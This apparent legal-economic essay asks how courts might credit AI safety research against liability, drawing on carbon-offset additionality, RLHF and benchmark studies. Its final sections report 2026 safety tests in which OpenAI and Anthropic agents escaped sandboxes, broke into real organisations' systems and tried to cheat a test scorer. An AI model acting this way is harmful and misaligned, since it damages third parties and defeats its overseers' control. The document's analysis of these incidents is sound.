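Double claiming happens when two parties count the same reduction. In a hypothetical case, a charity gives efficient stoves to families near Kariba, who then cut less firewood, and the charity sells credits for the trees they spare. If the forest project there also claims those trees, two buyers could each emit a tonne for every tonne saved. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, warn that more than half of cookstove projects operate in the same areas as forest projects.

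The Kariba project's developer disputes Verra's findings. NewsDay's *Kariba carbon credits dispute escalates* reports the developer's complaint that the findings lacked detail. Normally, a project that has received too many credits receives fewer later to make up the difference. Kariba had left the registry, so there were no later credits to reduce.

### Wind farms that needed no subsidy

The largest credit programme, the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism, let companies in rich countries meet part of their climate obligations by paying for projects in poorer ones. Under its financial test for additionality, a wind farm passed if its expected rate of return reached a benchmark only with the income from credits. The farm's developer supplied the figures, and officials often could not verify them.

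Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, checked the results without estimating anyone's profits. They collected data on 1,346 Indian wind farms, 476 of which had registered for credits. For each registered farm, they looked for an unregistered one built in the same state and year that was no larger, no windier and no closer to the electricity grid. If the worse farm went ahead without credits, the better one very likely would have too.

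One registered farm, at Jangi in Gujarat, had a capacity of 91.8 megawatts. Ten miles away, another company built a 7.5-megawatt farm in the same year without credits, in a less windy place and three miles further from a substation. The researchers found such a comparison for 257 of the registered farms, which accounted for 52 per cent of the credits approved for Indian wind power. Giving out the credits by lottery would have sent fewer of them to these farms. The true share of unnecessary credits is probably higher, because a farm could have been profitable without credits even if there was no comparable farm nearby.

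The method assumes that farms built in the same state and year did not differ in other ways that mattered, such as access to finance. The result held when the researchers compared only farms in the same village, or only farms with the same type of developer. They had also chosen a sector where experts expected the programme to do well.

### How many credits were real

Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, covering about a fifth of all the credits issued so far. They estimate that less than 16 per cent of those credits represented real reductions. Their rounded totals imply slightly more than 16 per cent, with 812 million of 972 million credits probably not real. The share varied widely by project type.

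| Type of project | Estimated share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying sulphur hexafluoride, an industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Improved forest management in the United States | 0% |

The studies behind the two zeros found no statistically significant reduction. Probst and colleagues counted this as no reduction at all, so their total could be missing a small real effect.

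The American forest projects show how a project can earn credits without changing anything. Their baselines were often based on the average amount of carbon in similar forests nearby. Landowners who had cut less timber than average for decades could enrol, carry on as before, and receive credits for storing more carbon than the average.

Cookstove projects often fall short because people do not use the stoves as planned. In a randomised trial of 187 Indian households, 40 per cent of those given a new stove kept using the old one as well, and families with new stoves burned about as much wood as the others. The researchers suspected that some were also cooking larger meals.

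Even in the relatively successful HFC-23 projects, destroying the gas earned so much money that some factories produced more of it so they could destroy it. Two plants cut their production of the gas when they could not claim credits.

The most recent large evaluation, *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026), combined six independent analyses of 44 projects. Each analysis compared the protected forest with unprotected forest that had faced similar pressures. Clearing had slowed in 36 of the projects, but the projects together had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the comparisons supported. The plausible range is wide, from about 5 to 27. Nine very large projects account for much of the excess, and without them the ratio falls to about 4.

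The projects had chosen their own reference areas and tended to choose forest that was easier to reach and so easier to clear. At one project in Peru, the average travel time to the nearest health centre was 25.5 hours from the protected forest but 13.8 hours from the reference area. Projects could also choose among several approved forecasting methods, and both they and the certifiers made more money from methods that produced more credits.

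Another team studied 52 forest projects and reached a similar conclusion in *Science* in 2025. According to iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre that took part, evidence of avoided deforestation supported only about 13 per cent of the credits available for sale. Several teams examined the same projects, so these forest studies are not wholly independent evidence.

*Paying to pollute* (VoxDev, 2025), a summary by economists of their study of Chinese factories, reports that companies selling carbon credits had forecast a 20 per cent fall in their emissions, but their emissions rose by 49 per cent over four years. The economists attribute most of the rise to the kind of company that applied, since growing firms were more likely to want new equipment. They attribute the rest to firms using their more efficient equipment to produce more.

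### Replies and reforms

Verra has defended its forest credits since the first critical studies appeared. It argues that the studies badly misjudge what the projects achieved because the researchers' comparison forests miss local causes of deforestation. The worry is reasonable, since nobody can observe what would have happened to a protected forest without protection. But Swinfield and colleagues cite an analysis that found a hidden cause would need several times the influence of the strongest measured one to account for the excess credits. Carbon Pulse's *Over-crediting in REDD+ not driven by “unobserved” variables* (2026) reports the same conclusion.

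Other defenders blamed the satellite data, arguing that the global maps used by academics detect less clearing than the maps made for each project. Swinfield and colleagues tested this inside 36 protected areas and found that the global map detected more clearing.

Verra's better argument is that critics often judge the market by rules it has since replaced. Under Verra's new forest method, independent data providers set baselines from past deforestation across a whole region, so a project can no longer pick its own reference area. Calyx Global, which rates carbon credits, reported in *VM0048 after two years* (April 2026) that the first credits under this method were about to appear. It is too early to know how accurate they will be. Verra and another large standard-setter have also stopped accepting wind farms in most countries.

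Some experts think the changes don't go far enough. Verra acknowledges that 4 of the 26 experts advising the market's main integrity body opposed approval of the new forest method. Swinfield and colleagues welcome the independent baselines but note that they are still forecasts, which new roads or changes in trade policy can make wrong. They would issue credits only after researchers have compared a project's results with similar unprotected forest.

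The researchers also defend many of the projects. In the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*, Julia Jones, a co-author of the study, says that "bad credits" do not necessarily mean "bad projects". Likewise, a developer's safety paper could be useful and still deserve a much smaller credit than the developer claims.

### Would another laboratory have published it?

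Porat and Posner would ask whether the developer's wrongful act made the benefit more likely. Testing for additionality instead means comparing a world with the developer's research to one without it.

Those two worlds usually differ in timing. Suppose the developer's technique removes $200 million of expected harm from competitors' systems in each of two years, after which a better technique replaces it. The developer claims the full $400 million. But another laboratory was working on the same idea and would have published it a year later. Competitors would then have had the second year's benefit anyway, so only $200 million is additional.

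The attributed risk falls from $1 billion to $800 million, so the plaintiff who suffered a tenth of the compensable harm receives $80 million instead of $100 million.

A court could look for evidence of the other laboratory's progress in drafts, conference submissions and the dates of its experiments. Some of this evidence would belong to competitors who are not in the lawsuit and do not want to share it. The developer would also be tempted to understate its rivals' progress, much as the forest projects overstated the threat to their trees. An independent expert should therefore set the date, for the same reason that Verra stopped letting projects choose their own reference areas.

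Timing is a further difficulty. If the court values the credit as a reasonable person would have on the day of deployment, it has to rely on a forecast, and the forecasts behind the forest credits failed. By the time of the trial, everyone may know that the rival published three months later. The court could keep the earlier valuation date and still use later events to check whether the developer's forecast was honest.

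### Would the developer have done it for commercial reasons?

A company that sells AI systems to banks needs models that follow instructions and do not leak customers' data. It will pay for much of the research that makes this possible whether or not a court offers a credit. It might also publish the results to recruit researchers or reassure customers. The decision to publish deserves separate attention, because a company can need a technique for its products and still have good commercial reasons to keep it secret.

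Under the usual carbon test, a project qualifies for credits only if it needed the income from them. Applied literally to AI, this test would deny a credit to a developer that published out of conscience, and to every developer whose paper came out before any law offered a credit. Whether that is the right result depends on what the credit is for. If it is meant to encourage sharing, crediting a paper that the developer would have published anyway achieves nothing. If it is meant to make the developer pay for its net effect on the world, motive is irrelevant, and the court only has to ask what would have happened without the developer.

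The $200 million in the running example follows the second approach. Under the first, a developer that would have published for commercial reasons gets no credit, and the plaintiff's award goes back up to $100 million.

A comparison like the one between the Indian wind farms could test whether the commercial motive alone was enough for an AI company to release a tool. If a smaller AI company, with less to gain from publishing, released a similar tool in the same year without expecting a credit, the larger company would probably have released its own without one. The comparison should be with another company, because universities routinely publish research. It would still be weaker than the comparison at Jangi, because both owners there presumably wanted to make money from wind, while AI companies differ much more in how they treat their research.

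The example of the American forests suggests also checking whether the prospect of a credit changed a developer's behaviour. A developer that has always published its safety work will compare well with an industry average, even if it would have published that work without a credit.

Giving a developer an undeserved safety credit would do more harm than wasting a research grant, because the credit would let the developer impose risk it hadn't offset. Calel and colleagues make a similar point about carbon credits. If a government subsidises a wind farm that didn't need the money, it wastes the money, but if it gives that farm a carbon credit, it also allows somebody else to pollute more.

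### Who gets the credit, and for how long?

Suppose the developer wrote its paper with a second AI company, and both face lawsuits. If each deducts the full $200 million, their combined liability falls by $400 million. The competitors that adopted the technique also owe $200 million less because their own attributed risk is lower, so the industry's total liability falls by $600 million for a $200 million reduction in risk.

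A court cannot easily take away the adopters' saving, but it can make the two authors share one credit. That would need some central record, since the lawsuits may happen years apart in different states. It would also be unclear what to do with the share of university co-authors, who have no liability to reduce. If their share disappeared, companies would have a reason to stop writing papers with them.

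Safety techniques can also stop working. A tool that detects deception in today's models might miss it in next year's, or a competitor might switch the tool off because it slows the system down. A carbon registry can keep some credits in reserve in case stored carbon is later released, but a court that reduces an award and closes the case would have no reserve. It would be in the same position as Verra after the Kariba project left.

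### What nobody can measure

Carbon credits are an encouraging model in one respect, because researchers were able to discover the errors. An avoided tonne of carbon dioxide is harder to establish than a tonne emitted by a power station, which is a physical quantity. But satellites record how much forest disappeared, and researchers can compare protected forests with thousands of unprotected ones. They have also tested their methods on simulated landscapes where they knew the right answer.

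Nothing similar exists for the risk of an AI catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cause $1 trillion of harm, a $400 million reduction in expected harm means its probability fell by 0.04 percentage points, perhaps from 0.10 per cent to 0.06 per cent. Several years without a catastrophe would be about equally likely at either probability. Nor can anyone observe what would have happened if the developer had not published its paper, so a court that overestimated the credit tenfold, as the forest projects collectively did, would probably never find out.

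Some parts of the claim are easier to check. Probst and colleagues discuss several cookstove methods, and the one with the lowest risk of excess credits measures stove or fuel use directly instead of asking people about it. A court could similarly require records of which competitors ran the developer's tool, on which models, and how often it caught faults that testers had planted. The credit should be zero if nobody ran the tool, because it removed no risk. Even if many companies ran it and it worked well, the court would still need someone's judgement of how much it had reduced the chance of a catastrophe. A developer that bears the burden of proof may be unable to supply a judgement that the court should trust.

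## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety work with mixed effects

Safety research can make AI systems more useful as well as less dangerous. More useful systems sell better and attract investment, which may bring more powerful systems sooner. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Several researchers who developed it were worried about AI safety, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. A court asked to give a safety credit for a technique like this would have to estimate the risk it added as well as the risk it removed.

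### How the technique works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. In a video game, the reward can be the score. But nobody knows how to write a formula for a well-cleaned table, and a system trained on a crude formula may satisfy it without cleaning the table. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues linked this problem to the fear that AI systems would pursue goals different from ours, and proposed that the system learn its reward from people.

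Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the better clip. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. It gave each clip a total reward and turned the two totals into a probability:

P(A over B) = exp(RA) / (exp(RA) + exp(RB))

RA and RB are the predicted rewards for clips A and B. If RA is 2 and RB is 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. If people choose A more often than that, training widens the gap between the two rewards.

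The system then practises against the reward model, which can score far more behaviour than people have time to watch. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the system did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although the researchers had no formula for scoring one. The researchers kept collecting comparisons during training because the system could otherwise exploit mistakes in the reward model.

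### From backflips to ChatGPT

OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of internet text. A model trained this way does not reliably follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

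The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of its answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but it was not significantly less biased on two standard tests. Its scores fell on some other language tests, a loss the team called an "alignment tax", though mixing in some of GPT-3's original training greatly reduced it.

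The contractors preferred the much smaller model. A safety researcher could take this as evidence that the model did more of what people wanted, and a sales department as evidence that training on human feedback was worth more to customers than a hundredfold increase in size.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it had used InstructGPT's methods with slight changes, such as having trainers write both sides of a conversation. It credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful answers. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

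Jan Leike, who worked on both the 2017 paper and InstructGPT, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that RLHF was how developers were then aligning language models. He was starting a new safety team at OpenAI because he did not think the method would scale. By 2026 developers also used feedback from other AI models and reinforcement learning in which a program checks maths answers or runs the model's code. Human comparisons are still useful where no program can check the answer, such as in judging tone, but companies publish too little about their training to show how much it still depends on these comparisons.

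### Did RLHF speed up commercial AI?

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, left OpenAI at the start of 2021 and published a defence of his work on RLHF in early 2023. He argued that researchers need to try simple solutions before they can make progress on harder problems, and that by building a system they learn things about its failures that they could not learn from argument. More ambitious safety methods also need the same techniques. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

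He thought the commercial use of RLHF had done little harm, because RLHF was not yet very important to companies' revenue and training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. His "wild guess" was that his own work at OpenAI, including early work on training language models, had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

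Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He said that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and had been trained to talk directly to the public, who had not noticed how good language models had become. He added that the underlying model had also improved since GPT-3.

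By the end of the exchange, Christiano and Habryka agreed that $10 billion was plausible as a small percentage of all AI investment, broadly defined, but they still disagreed about how far ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen, partly because he expected more of the new money to go directly into building the most powerful systems. Habryka also worried about the number of companies joining the race.

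Microsoft's Bing chatbot began behaving erratically and aggressively in February 2023. Habryka cited an outside observer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and argued that the result was not a viable product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Bing repeated itself a great deal, whereas some older models trained without RLHF did not. Even if the guess was right, Bing is limited evidence because it was one product and differed from ChatGPT in other ways, including its connection to a search engine.

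### The same delay on both sides

If somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway, its developers are responsible for less of its harm, but they also deserve less credit for its benefit. Carbon credits raise the same problem of additionality, which is whether a reduction in emissions would have happened without the credit. Habryka complained that defenders of RLHF had told him both that the work would probably not have happened without them and that its commercial effects would have happened anyway.

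Christiano answered that his team worked on RLHF before it mattered much commercially. If companies would have adopted it at about the same date regardless, the early work gave safety researchers a few extra years with the technique without making the products arrive sooner. This argument is consistent, but it depends on what companies would have done without the early work, and Habryka pointed out that few organisations without connections to the original researchers had set up their own RLHF teams.

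Christiano also conceded that the early start was worth less than he had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on fairly small language models, but they turned out to need models about a hundred times larger. Researchers could have worked on something else and returned to these methods when the models were ready.

### What safety benchmarks measure

A developer might try to avoid this argument by showing that its technique improved scores on a safety benchmark, a standard test of some safety property. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such tests measure anything different from general ability. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

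The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used the first principal component of these scores, the weighted combination on which the models differed most, as each model's capability score. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They adjusted the safety scores where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. The correlation is 100 per cent if the rankings are identical and minus 100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other.

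| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good conversation, as judged by another model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks people use to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
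| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between the capability benchmarks for these models was 67.5 per cent. GPQA is on the list because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability.

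MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are the most relevant benchmarks for RLHF because they test how well a model satisfies human preferences, which is what RLHF trains it to do. A developer could improve both scores by building a larger model. If a safety property improves whenever models get larger, much of the improvement would probably have happened without any safety research, and a court should not credit the developer for that part.

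But the study does not show that RLHF is only capability research. It compares different models, whereas Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 models of the same size and design. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, and model size cannot explain the difference. Ren and colleagues accept that a measure can mislead when it is used to compare models but still be useful for comparing techniques on one model. They would not rely on researchers to keep to such comparisons, because in earlier work researchers stopped doing so once a benchmark became popular.

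The benchmarks with negative correlations also need careful interpretation. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge and then reverses the score, so more knowledgeable models almost inevitably do worse. The correlation for sycophancy was almost the same, −65.6 per cent, in base models, which have not had RLHF. This suggests that RLHF is not the main cause, although people may reward a model for agreeing with them.

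The study has other limits. It left out areas without established benchmarks, such as detecting hidden behaviour planted in a model. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since a useless test could have one. A correlation also cannot measure how much a technique changed the chance of a catastrophe.

### Later tests

There appears to be no direct rebuttal of *Safetywashing*, but research from 2026 supports some of its findings and complicates others. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including the accuracy score from BBQ, a test of social bias. Models' rankings on that score matched their rankings on reasoning tests better than their rankings on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found something similar for one part of BBQ. Desai and colleagues note that the BBQ accuracy score is often the only bias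 result companies report when they release a model.

They also found that safety benchmarks meant to test the same thing often ranked models quite differently. The benchmarks might define safety differently, so the disagreement doesn't prove that any of them is bad. But a developer could report whichever benchmark made its technique look best, much as forest projects chose among forecasting methods.

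The choice of metric matters even within one benchmark. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of AI systems' actions are unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe records equally, had a 71 per cent correlation with a general knowledge test, while the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 16 per cent. A program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on R-Judge's official metric. A court that relied on that metric could give credit for a tool that cannot distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

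Wang and colleagues also show how unreliable small samples can be. Their 16 per cent figure was 85 per cent when they had tested only nine models. *Safetywashing* used 26 models, so its largest correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but its smaller ones could easily change with a different set of models.

Newer tests of AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to act on a user's behalf, give some reason to expect that greater capability can make models less safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and reports preliminary evidence from several that more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. Most RLHF research was done before these agents were common, so an early estimate of RLHF's benefits could have missed this effect.

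None of these tests produces a dollar figure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and argues that the field has neglected the methods safety engineers developed over decades to model and measure risk. A court would need something like those methods to estimate expected harm from a benchmark score.

### Subtracting the added risk

In the running example, the developer's technique earns a $200 million credit after the court excludes the benefit that another laboratory would have provided a year later. Suppose the technique also makes competitors' products more useful, and the competitors spend the extra revenue on stronger models that add $100 million of expected catastrophic harm during that year. The credit then falls to $100 million, which raises the attributed risk from $800 million to $900 million. The plaintiff who suffered a tenth of the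 compensable harm receives $90 million instead of $80 million.

If the paper removed $200 million of risk at other companies and added $100 million, it made their systems only $100 million safer. The court has to subtract the added risk because the developer asks to be judged by its paper's effect at those companies. Any extra risk from the developer's own model is already counted in the attributed risk, so the court should not subtract it again.

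Ignoring capability spillovers would also affect which research a developer chooses. Suppose it can publish either this technique or a monitoring tool that removes $150 million of risk and adds none. The monitoring tool does more good overall. But if credits count only the risk removed, the technique earns $50 million more in credit, and it may also improve the developer's own products.

The court should measure the added risk over the same period as the benefit. If the technique would have added another $100 million in the second year, the developer should not lose credit for that, because the other laboratory's paper would have had the same effect. But some commercial effects last longer. A product launched a year early might persuade investors to build data centres or bring new companies into the race, and the risk from those decisions would remain after the other laboratory published.

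The size of the credit is very sensitive to this estimate.

| Risk the technique added | Net effect on other companies' risk | Credit | Plaintiff's award |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million lower | $200 million | $80 million |
| $100 million | $100 million lower | $100 million | $90 million |
| $200 million | No change | None | $100 million |
| $300 million | $100 million higher | None | $100 million |

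The credit cannot fall below zero because it is only a deduction. Christiano and Habryka disagree by enough to move a developer from one end of this table to the other. The middle of Christiano's range for ChatGPT is two and a half weeks of faster progress, and the middle of Habryka's is twelve. If two and a half weeks added $100 million of risk, and the risk grew in proportion, twelve weeks would add $480 million, and the developer would get no credit.

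They agreed that faster progress was harmful, but that is also open to argument. Christiano thought that holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, followed by faster and more abrupt progress. He thought this and similar effects cancelled most of the benefit of slowing down. Someone who thought they outweighed the benefit would count the acceleration as a further reduction in risk and give the developer more than $200 million.

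The effect on safety could also be negative. Critics of RLHF argue that it can hide problems, because a model trained to please human judges may learn to look good to them without being safe. Developers might then deploy it with more confidence than it deserves. Christiano replied that companies would otherwise cover up the same problems with cruder fixes, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers for researchers to study.

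The parties' experts could therefore agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about whether the research had raised or lowered the chance of a catastrophe. A developer could more easily argue for credit for a narrow tool that checks models for one dangerous fault, provided it did not also help competitors build stronger models.

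## Shared safety work and real intrusions by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during safety tests. Both companies also publish safety research and give away some of their tools. Neither is known to have asked a court to credit that work against the harm, but their records show how the tests for such a credit would apply to real research and victims.

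### The intrusions

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to be isolated from the outside world, and left off some of the safeguards in customers' versions so that it could see the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in a service that supplied them with software packages. They also used the service as a message board.

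Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to find answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and, according to OpenAI's longer technical report, downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

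Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. In a summary in the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test, and that they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to beat, so the attack gained them nothing.

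OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and decided they did not need to stop it. The company already monitored the written reasoning of many models for signs of misbehaviour, but not in these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

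Anthropic's intrusions were smaller. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. It described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, Irregular. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database and kept going after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. By the time it published, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

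Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. They do differ from OpenAI's, since OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier while Anthropic's used a connection people had left open by mistake. But each company is assessing its own conduct, and both had tested powerful models without their usual safeguards or adequate monitoring.

Either set of intrusions could count as a near miss under Weil's proposal. OpenAI called its intrusions a "warning shot" and wrote that models were reaching a level of ability "that could allow for real loss of control". A plaintiff would certainly quote this, but a court couldn't get a value for N from it, and neither company has published an estimate of the expected catastrophic harm from its tests.

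### The lawsuits

Hugging Face, the most obvious plaintiff, had not sued OpenAI by the end of September. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing as compensation, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. He had also said he saw no malicious intent, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported in July. That would make punitive damages harder to win under current law, though a plaintiff could still try to prove recklessness from the missed warnings.

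Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. The group was not a victim of the intrusion, but it claims it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's complaint that OpenAI insists on "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". Weil's scheme rests on the same economic argument, but the group wants a court order against unauthorised access and unsafe practices, not a payment for risk.

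On 12 November, nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and another developer. They want a California court to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*).

Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. He wants the court to order changes to how the company operates, make it give up profits from the alleged violations, and impose a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI had told his investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be far larger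 if the court also counted misleading statements to the public.

As of mid-November, no court had ruled on California's claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. None of these three suits seeks damages for a catastrophe that did not happen, so there is no attributed risk from which to deduct a credit for safety work.

OpenAI's safety work could still matter to the nuisance claim. California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, and OpenAI can reply that testing helps it build safer models. The court would then consider benefits to other people when deciding liability, as the New Hampshire judges considered passers-by in the case of the fallen power line. But the state is objecting to unsafe testing, so OpenAI would have to show what the public gained from running these tests without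 monitors. By OpenAI's own account, the monitors would probably have caught the problem.

### What the companies had already shared

Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for testing AI models, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation, and one AI model plays the users and tools in it while the model being tested responds. Another model then scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception. In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 leading models from several companies. Some models tried to report their employers for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets.

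The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used an early version of Petri when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is good evidence that an outsider found the tool useful, but Sonnet 4.5 is Anthropic's model, so any benefit is already counted in Anthropic's N. To claim a spillover, Anthropic would need to show that another developer used Petri to find a dangerous fault in its own model and then fixed it, which downloads and citations cannot establish.

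OpenAI and Anthropic had also run their internal safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions on some hallucination tests, so they made fewer mistakes but were less useful.

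These tests produced findings about a competitor's models, but a finding doesn't reduce risk until someone acts on it. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it had released earlier that month, did better in several of the same areas. However, OpenAI had presumably been working on those areas already, and sycophancy and made-up answers were well-known faults. If Anthropic's tests led to a fix, both companies might claim credit, Anthropic for finding the fault and OpenAI for repairing it. OpenAI's share of the credit would already be counted in its N.

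Anthropic's August 2026 paper on automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that carry out safety research, dealt with ten target failures and involved 28 human researchers. Such systems might eventually find faults faster than people can. But fixing a chosen failure in an experiment falls far short of reducing the risk from a competitor's commercial system. This research also has the largest potential capability spillover of the work considered here, because an AI system that can design and run a safety experiment can probably do the same for an experiment meant to make models more powerful.

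### Credit for the older work

Petri and the exchange of tests both came before the intrusions, so a court could consider them even if it valued N as of the day of the tests. With that valuation date, it could not consider the August 2026 paper, which came later.

The two older projects fit the other requirements less well. The offsetting-benefits rule requires the benefit to depend on the wrong, but neither project did. Anthropic could have released Petri without letting its models into anyone's database, and the two companies could have tested each other's models without running the cybersecurity tests that went wrong. Only a unit as wide as the research programme would include the two projects, and for OpenAI that unit could also include the other incidents it reported to California.

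Additionality would also be hard to prove. Petri runs on Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute, so part of the credit for any benefit belongs to a government body that has no liability to reduce. Other researchers were also building automated tests, and someone else might have released a similar tool within months. The exchange of tests would have been harder to replace because each company needed the other's cooperation, but outside researchers could have run many similar tests on the public versions of the models.

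### When the safety test causes the harm

The tests that went wrong were safety work. OpenAI uses them to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and Anthropic gives a similar reason for running them. A developer could argue that the same act caused the harm and the benefit, just as the unauthorised ear operation both caused and prevented pain.

The agents exploited at least two previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, which the company could then repair before a criminal found them. Companies pay penetration testers to find such flaws. If Hugging Face sued for its losses, OpenAI could argue that the court should deduct the value of learning about the flaws from the damages. The same tort would have both harmed and benefited Hugging Face's interest in secure computers.

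The argument has some force, but a court could reasonably refuse the deduction. A company that hires a penetration tester chooses the date, sets limits and makes sure nobody copies its customers' data. Hugging Face had no such choice, and it had to investigate the attack before it knew who was behind it. A deduction would also affect only Hugging Face's compensation, and the repairs would barely reduce the worldwide risk that N measures.

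The organisations in Anthropic's incidents gained even less to set against the intrusions. Claude got in by basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and an ordinary security check could have found the same problems.

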